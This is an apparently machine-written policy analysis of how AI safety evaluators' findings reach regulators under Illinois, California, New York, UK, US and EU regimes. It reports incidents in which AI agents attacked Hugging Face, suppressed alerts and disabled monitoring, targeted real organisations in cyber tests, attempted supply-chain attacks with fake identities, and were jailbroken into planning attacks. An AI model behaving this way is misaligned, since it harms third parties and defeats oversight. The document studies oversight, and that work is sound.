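Anthropic has also proposed a route outside the company. A draft federal bill it had circulated in Congress leaked in September. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request, according to his statement in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

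An evaluator's finding could then help stop a release, but the evaluator would still have no veto, because the department would have to bring the case and a judge would have to agree. Calvin objected that the draft set an extremely high bar for blocking a model and overrode significant parts of state law. Cimino accepted that the draft needed improvement and said Anthropic would revise the language on state law.

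The court would also depend on the quality of the assessment. A company that picked a lenient evaluator could use a favourable report as its defence, so the bill would need the system for assigning evaluators in Anthropic's June framework.

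## Audit laws in Illinois, California and New York and who receives the findings

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed voluntarily to every outside evaluation covered so far. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the AI safety laws of California and New York. But the auditor reports to the company, which can remove material before the state sees the report.

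### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

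Each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. One example is a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and published the documents the Act requires.

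The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe. A company could release a dangerous model and still pass if its framework allowed the release. It can also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026, an auditor under this law would have checked the company against the weaker version. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little or keep its promises vague.

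The most useful part of the audit may be the required assessment of internal controls, which must cover how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for compliance. An auditor could use this assessment to report that a safety team has no way to challenge a launch, even if the company's framework never promised one.

### From the auditor to the state

Suppose an auditor finds in 2028 that a company released a model without a test that its framework required.

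The company chose this auditor and pays it. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture could be a hard case, because selling services built on Claude is not the same as owning part of Anthropic. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, the rule would clearly stop it from hiring Goodfire, but would not stop OpenAI from doing so.

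The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. However, the company can require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality.

The auditor describes the missed test in a signed report, with the company's reasons for skipping it and any recommendations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow.

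Illinois officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act gives them only the redacted version. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected that they might sometimes obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit or from a company that volunteers it. By contrast, Congress receives the Pentagon's weapons reports with the same content that the Secretary of Defense receives.

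The Act neither requires nor expressly allows the auditor to report to anyone outside the company, and a confidentiality clause could forbid it. Financial auditors, by contrast, must report some illegal acts to the SEC if the company refuses to. The Act also doesn't give the AI auditor the right to dispute a redaction, although METR negotiated that right with Anthropic. A statutory auditor whose contract doesn't add this right could therefore have less freedom to speak than a nonprofit that the company let in voluntarily.

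A company could also avoid the report altogether. The 30 days start when the company receives the report, so if it learned of the missed test during the audit, it could end the contract before the auditor finished. It would still need an audit that year, and a second firm might find the same fault. But the Act does not require the company to announce the change of auditor, although companies must announce a change of financial auditor.

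### What follows a bad finding

The Illinois audit does not delay releases. It is annual and models can come out at any time of year, so the auditor in the example would probably find the missed test after the model's public release. The company does not have to respond to the recommendations, although the next year's auditor could point out that it ignored them.

Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. A company that breaches the framework, skips the audit, fails to publish the report or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

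The ban on misleading statements may matter more than the fines. The company writes the summary, but readers can compare it with the redacted report published alongside it. If the summary claimed full compliance when the auditor had found a serious deviation, the Attorney General would have a fairly simple case, unless the redactions had removed the finding.

### What the state hears directly

Large developers must also send Illinois officials, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could cover the internal-only models that OpenAI's agreement with Transluce keeps out of Transluce's public report. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and the state must keep them confidential.

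Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. The definition is narrow. Three of its four categories involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into the fourth category, and OpenAI would have made that judgement first.

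Members of the public can also report incidents to the state. An outside evaluator could use this channel, but the Act does not protect the evaluator against a breach-of-contract claim for doing so. The state must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### California's voluntary verifiers and its register

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires companies to hire one. The first, SB 813, takes effect on January 1. The office of its author, Sen. McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations can charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

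Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature. The report covers its methods, its funding and changes to its governance, but not what it found at any company. The law therefore doesn't require a verifier to tell the state about a serious danger it discovers.

Earlier drafts gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer. At first, certification by an approved organisation would have given a model's developer a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, a court can consider the audit as evidence but does not have to accept it. The change was probably an improvement, since the original defence would have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient certifier. But it also removed the main reason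 to take part, leaving only reputation and whatever weight a court gives the audit.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, it requires anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law to join a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe gaps in the auditor's access, so a company that shares the whole report cannot easily present a restricted audit as a thorough one.

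AB 1405 has better rules on conflicts of interest than the Illinois law. Auditors cannot evaluate their own work, which is the problem that Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI raises. They cannot assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. They also cannot negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no waiting period.

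These rules probably won't cover most of METR's and Apollo's current evaluations, because those examine models and research practices rather than compliance with state law. They could cover an audit that a company commissioned to show that it follows California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both bills and called them complementary, which is accurate in that one defines who is expert and the other sets rules of conduct. But California's own AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, and the two laws regulate a market in which nobody is required to buy an audit.

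### New York's missing audit

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general. Legislators removed these requirements and the bill's protection for employees who report risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

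The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still mentions outside evaluators. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that involved none can comply by saying so. The law doesn't give evaluators a right to see the summary beforehand or correct it, though the company could face a penalty if the summary is materially misleading.

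Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois. Developers share the office's costs, as they do in Illinois, but do not choose who receives the money. The office could use some of that money to hire people who can read technical reports, although it will receive no audits under this law.

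### Who can report a danger

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they take concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Illinois follows the same model and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), strengthens the duties on internal reporting.

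The Illinois Act bars a developer from using a contract or policy to stop these employees from reporting, and from retaliating against them for it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the Act. The employee may report to the emergency management agency, the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues in similar roles who have the authority to investigate.

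Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send any employee who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. The monthly deadline is firmer than NASA's requirement of a "timely" answer to dissent. Officers and directors, except any the employee has accused, see the disclosures and responses every quarter. But the people who run the channel work for the company, which could meet the monthly requirement by reporting only that the investigation continues.

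The Illinois Act does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so it would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR even if it had applied to him. He could have reported a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, but an employee who explains to METR how a monitor works is usually not reporting a danger.

The laws give evaluators little whistleblower protection. The Illinois Act protects "covered employees" and does not mention contractors. Surrounding provisions, such as the notices that a developer must post in its workplaces, suggest that the legislature meant the developer's own staff. But the definition does not specify whose employee the person must be, so an evaluator's employee might argue that it covers them. California's AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report that the audit firm has broken the auditing rules, but not those who report that the AI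 company's model is dangerous. New York's law has no section on whistleblowers.

### Federal law and the White House accord

McNerney's office justified California's law by describing Washington as "unable or unwilling" to act. Illinois allows federal law to replace part of its own. A company can comply with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reporting. According to Nathan Calvin, Anthropic's draft federal bill would have left the states less room to regulate.

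Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report that month. These are also the main parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley system for company accounts. The SEC can punish a company that breaks the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that replaced its auditor to avoid an unwelcome finding would break no law. The companies could strengthen their promise by publishing the auditor's contract, including who receives the full report and what the auditor may say after leaving.

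### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The case tests whether published findings about an AI company can lead to enforcement.

The complaint makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or threatens a considerable number of people. Bonta's office also enforces the penalties in SB 53, but these two claims rest on much older and broader law.

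California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. The total could be much higher if each misled user counted as a violation, but the court order would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

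Most of the evidence in press accounts came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a later OpenAI research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

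METR's influence on the case is harder to establish. The complaint gives the number of agents in the attack as about 700, the figure that METR and Redwood published in August, but the state could also have obtained it from OpenAI. The timing is also inconclusive, because OpenAI had already disclosed the attack in July, before METR's team arrived. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, defended the company by listing the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps it had taken since the attack. He said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

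The suit shows that a state can learn things an evaluator cannot. Bonta, whose office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These were not 80 attacks on other companies, and many could have been minor. Still, the number is relevant to whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, which was outside METR's agreed scope. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the count exceeds what outside researchers had identified. It also reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from raising concerns. Pravda.ru is a weak source, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

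The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test its models. To prove this, he would need to show what OpenAI knew beforehand. An evaluator's report from before an incident, with a warning and the name of the person who received it, would be much better evidence than one written afterwards, as METR's report on the attack was.

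### Should evaluators report straight to a regulator?

In the findings of the RAISE Act, New York's legislature argued for government reporting because, although developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. The same reasoning supports sending an evaluator's full report to the state, because a company that can redact the report controls what the regulator knows. A regulator with the full reports could also compare companies and notice a weakness that several share, which confidential evaluations of single companies might miss.

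AI companies' strongest objection to sharing full reports is that they may reveal secrets, such as the details Anthropic removed from METR's report. That is a good reason to withhold a report from the public but a weaker reason to withhold it from officials, who can protect it as Illinois already protects incident reports. The report could still leak, and the risk would grow if every state demanded its own copy.

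Candour is harder to protect when findings may reach the state. OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 incidents, and the number then appeared in a lawsuit against the company. A company that expects its auditor's notes to reach a prosecutor will probably have lawyers sit in on interviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor who reports only to the company finds 60% of serious problems and a third of those reach the state, so the state learns of 20%. If direct reporting makes staff so cautious that the auditor finds only 30%, but all of those reach the state, the state learns of more problems while the company learns of fewer. Safety could then suffer, because the company is the one that has to fix them.

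A regulator also needs staff who can understand the findings it receives and the power to act on them. Illinois gave the job to an emergency management agency, which could use fees from developers to hire AI specialists but has no power under the Act to stop a release. Hundreds of pages of technical findings would do little good if nobody at the agency could tell which ones were urgent.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. The auditor could be required to report to the state only if the company dismissed it before it finished, removed a finding that affected the auditor's conclusions, or refused to correct a serious violation after the board had heard about it. Staff could then talk to the auditor about ordinary mistakes without expecting a prosecutor to read the notes. Financial auditors' record of reporting illegal acts to the SEC suggests that AI auditors would rarely report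 under such a duty, and that a regulator would have to check whether they were avoiding it.

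## Government evaluators and expert panels in Britain, the United States and the European Union

A government that tests AI models itself gets the findings directly, without waiting for a company's auditor to pass them on. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both examine advanced models, sometimes before release, but only with the developers' consent. The European Union has given its regulator legal powers over developers, and a panel of outside scientists can urge the regulator to use them.

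### Britain's institute and the prime minister

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023. It justified creating a public body in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* by arguing that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department, which had housed AISI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced that AISI would be part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside a taskforce that promotes the use of AI in public services. The taskforce reports to the head of the civil service and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, but the announcement does not specify whom AISI reports to.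 Narayan appears to be responsible for AISI, since a committee chair who complained about it in September copied him on the complaint.

AISI's new position brings it close to Burnham, who can act on its warnings. In late November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him about the risks of AI systems that help to build their successors. Speaking to a committee of MPs on November 30, Burnham quoted their view, which they had called highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

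The letter was only part of the reason Burnham changed his mind. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and one commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to persuade him. Burnham also chose to have the letter published, and a prime minister who disliked its conclusions could probably have kept it private.

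Many of the statistics in the directors' letter came from the developers' own internal estimates, according to a summary by the Russian business magazine Inc. The letter also warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so officials may learn late what those models can do.

### Testing by permission

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

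Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

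Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. The company may have been complying with the request or making its own commercial choice. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A foreign government had been able to interrupt a British evaluator's work without any British official's agreement.

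No statute specifies who may see AISI's results or when it must publish them. AISI publishes many findings, but it says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and research objectives. A developer could also make confidentiality a condition of access, since it does not have to grant access.

### What Parliament hears

AISI has no legal duty to report to Parliament. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* in 2025 to keep both Houses informed of the institute's work. This promise leaves the minister to decide what counts as an update.

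MPs have struggled to find out which developers give AISI access to their models before release. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. But in January 2026, when asked in a parliamentary question whether four American companies had given such access, Narayan answered that the government did not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

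The Business and Trade Committee asked in July 2026 to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that AISI had not confirmed the request until September and had then offered a date when members would be away. AISI was very busy that summer, so this may have been poor administration rather than evasion. But the committee could only protest, whereas the Pentagon's testing director must report to Congress every January whether or not anyone asks.

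### Following one finding: GPT-6 Astra

AISI's report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed an incident in the institute's own tests. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a hacking exercise against simulated networks, with internet access and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off, to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent targeted real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events identified, and that the instructions had named several systems as out of scope. AISI told GitHub, the developer platform involved, before publishing.

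AISI then tested Astra for similar behaviour, this time in simulation, by looking for unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI had access to Astra before release.

OpenAI probably knew of the finding before it began releasing Astra on September 3. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the system card described independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities, but OpenAI's launch announcement left these findings out. Socket sells protection against such attacks. AISI published its own report on September 28, more than three weeks after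 the release began.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. Socket quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to the OpenAI system card. OpenAI's results and the contrary ones could both be right, because they come from different situations.

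*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust the defence, which a developer might offer, that Astra knew it was in a simulation. When the researchers recreated the July exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a test.

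OpenAI strengthened its protections before the launch. *Path to Astra* describes new safeguards against unauthorised actions, and the system card announces broader monitoring for misbehaviour. But the company already had reason to do this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the new safeguards are weak evidence that AISI influenced OpenAI. To judge that influence, outsiders would need a dated record of AISI's recommendations and OpenAI's answers, which no British law requires. They also cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI argued for a delay because of the finding.

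### A finding that another agency can use

A government evaluator can pass its results to other public bodies. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. A run with GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, published a companion post telling British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

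The companion post described a practical use for the finding that did not depend on OpenAI. It also said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The simulated company had no human defenders, and a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

### The American center and the Commerce Department

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, so its findings go up to the Secretary of Commerce. The department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. Congress did not create the center, so when it began, no law sent its reports to Congress as one does for the Pentagon tester's reports.

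OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint results on one model from each company. In September 2025 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof of American dominance. The evaluation may have been sound, but the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes American AI and so has less reason to publicise an equally critical report on an American model.

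In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government a preview of certain models before any other partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, and groups on the left and right have written to ask for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The request to keep models from AISI reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, so CAISI is not the only office that influences pre-release testing.

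The Commerce Department can restrict access to a model as well as advise. On June 12 it used a rarely invoked export-control power to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models.

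The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, complains that the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. In this case a finding took a model off the market, but legislators could not examine the finding beforehand. According to MLex, an official later told Congress that the temporary block was part of an effort to create standards for evaluating the most powerful models.

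### The European panel and its alerts

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the office. The Commission selects the experts, and a regulation it adopted in March 2025 caps their number at 60. They must be independent of AI developers, publish a declaration of interests and take no instructions from anyone.

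Suppose that the experts come to suspect that a chatbot's underlying model could help criminals to attack hospitals across Europe.

1. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from the developer, if the panel needs it for its work and the request is proportionate.

2. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect either of two things. One is that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The other is that the model meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law.

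3. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

4. The Commission informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself, with access that can extend to source code. It can appoint outside experts for the evaluation, including members of the panel.

5. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

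The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion, not proof, to send an alert. Columbia's engineers had only a suspicion when they asked for photographs. But after an alert the Commission "may" use its powers and does not have to. Article 90 sets no deadline for its decision and does not require it to explain inaction to the public.

Article 90 does not require anyone to announce the panel's alerts, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has ever issued one. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models date only from August 2026, so a long record of alerts would be surprising. The Commission must report to the European Parliament on how the Act is working, but the Act does not require it to forward individual alerts.

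### What developers send the AI Office

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time the model goes on the market. They can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim version on time.

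The report must include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and explain why the developer chose those evaluators. If the developer used none, the code requires it to show either that the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or that it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

This is a better route to a regulator than an Illinois auditor has, because the AI Office generally receives the developer's own report without redactions. The confidentiality exception could still be large. OpenAI's standard contract treated an assessor's work on an unreleased model as confidential, and a developer that writes such a contract may be able to cite it to justify leaving out the assessor's report. The AI Office could close this gap by asking for the report under its powers to demand information. The duty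 applies when a company places a model on the market, so a model it uses only internally may never trigger it.

### Should evaluators report to legislators?

Some British politicians want to give AISI a basis in law. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* proposes adding regulatory powers, and an MP called for a stronger statutory remit in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). In October 2025, a peer asked whether AISI's advisory role would become binding. The government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

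In the United States, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The Secretary of Energy would then send Congress recommendations on oversight.

Congress can commission some tests without a new law. GAO covertly tested four popular chatbots at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan and published the results in November 2026. All four at first refused to help plan attacks, but investigators got a plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. GAO did not need the companies' permission, but it could test only publicly available versions.

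The most obvious objection to reporting more to legislators is that a detailed account of how a model helps attackers could help other attackers. GAO dealt with this by withholding its prompts. It named the four chatbots but did not say which one produced each plan, so senators cannot tell which company to question about a particular plan. The Pentagon's practice of sending a full classified report and an unclassified version would suit AI better. Britain has a similar precedent in Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which reads secret material and publishes redacted reports.

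A reporting duty would not free an evaluator from political control. The Secretary of Defense cut most of the staff of the Pentagon's testing office, although the office kept its legal right to report to Congress. In Britain the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and on its committees, so MPs may be less willing than an opposition-led Congress to defend an evaluator whose findings are inconvenient to the government. Legislators also have a political interest in frightening test results, which attract more attention at hearings than reassuring ones. An evaluator that depends on legislators for money could learn to emphasise frightening results.

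Legislators also lack technical expertise. An MP who read only that AI had broken into AISI's hardened network might not see why the configuration error mattered. Congress can turn to GAO's specialists, and Parliament has a small science office, but neither has many people who could challenge an evaluator's methods. This is a better reason to hire advisers than to leave the reports with ministers, few of whom could check them either.

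The risk to access is harder to answer, because while testing is voluntary, a company that expects every finding to reach a committee may stop offering its models. Legislators could avoid this by making access compulsory before they require full reports. Until then, they could require AISI and CAISI to report which developers supplied a model, how long the testers had it, and whether the developer responded to their recommendations. Such a report would reveal few technical secrets. Narayan declined to give Parliament that kind of information in January 2026, but eight months later de Zoete told a committee that AISI did not have Anthropic's latest model.
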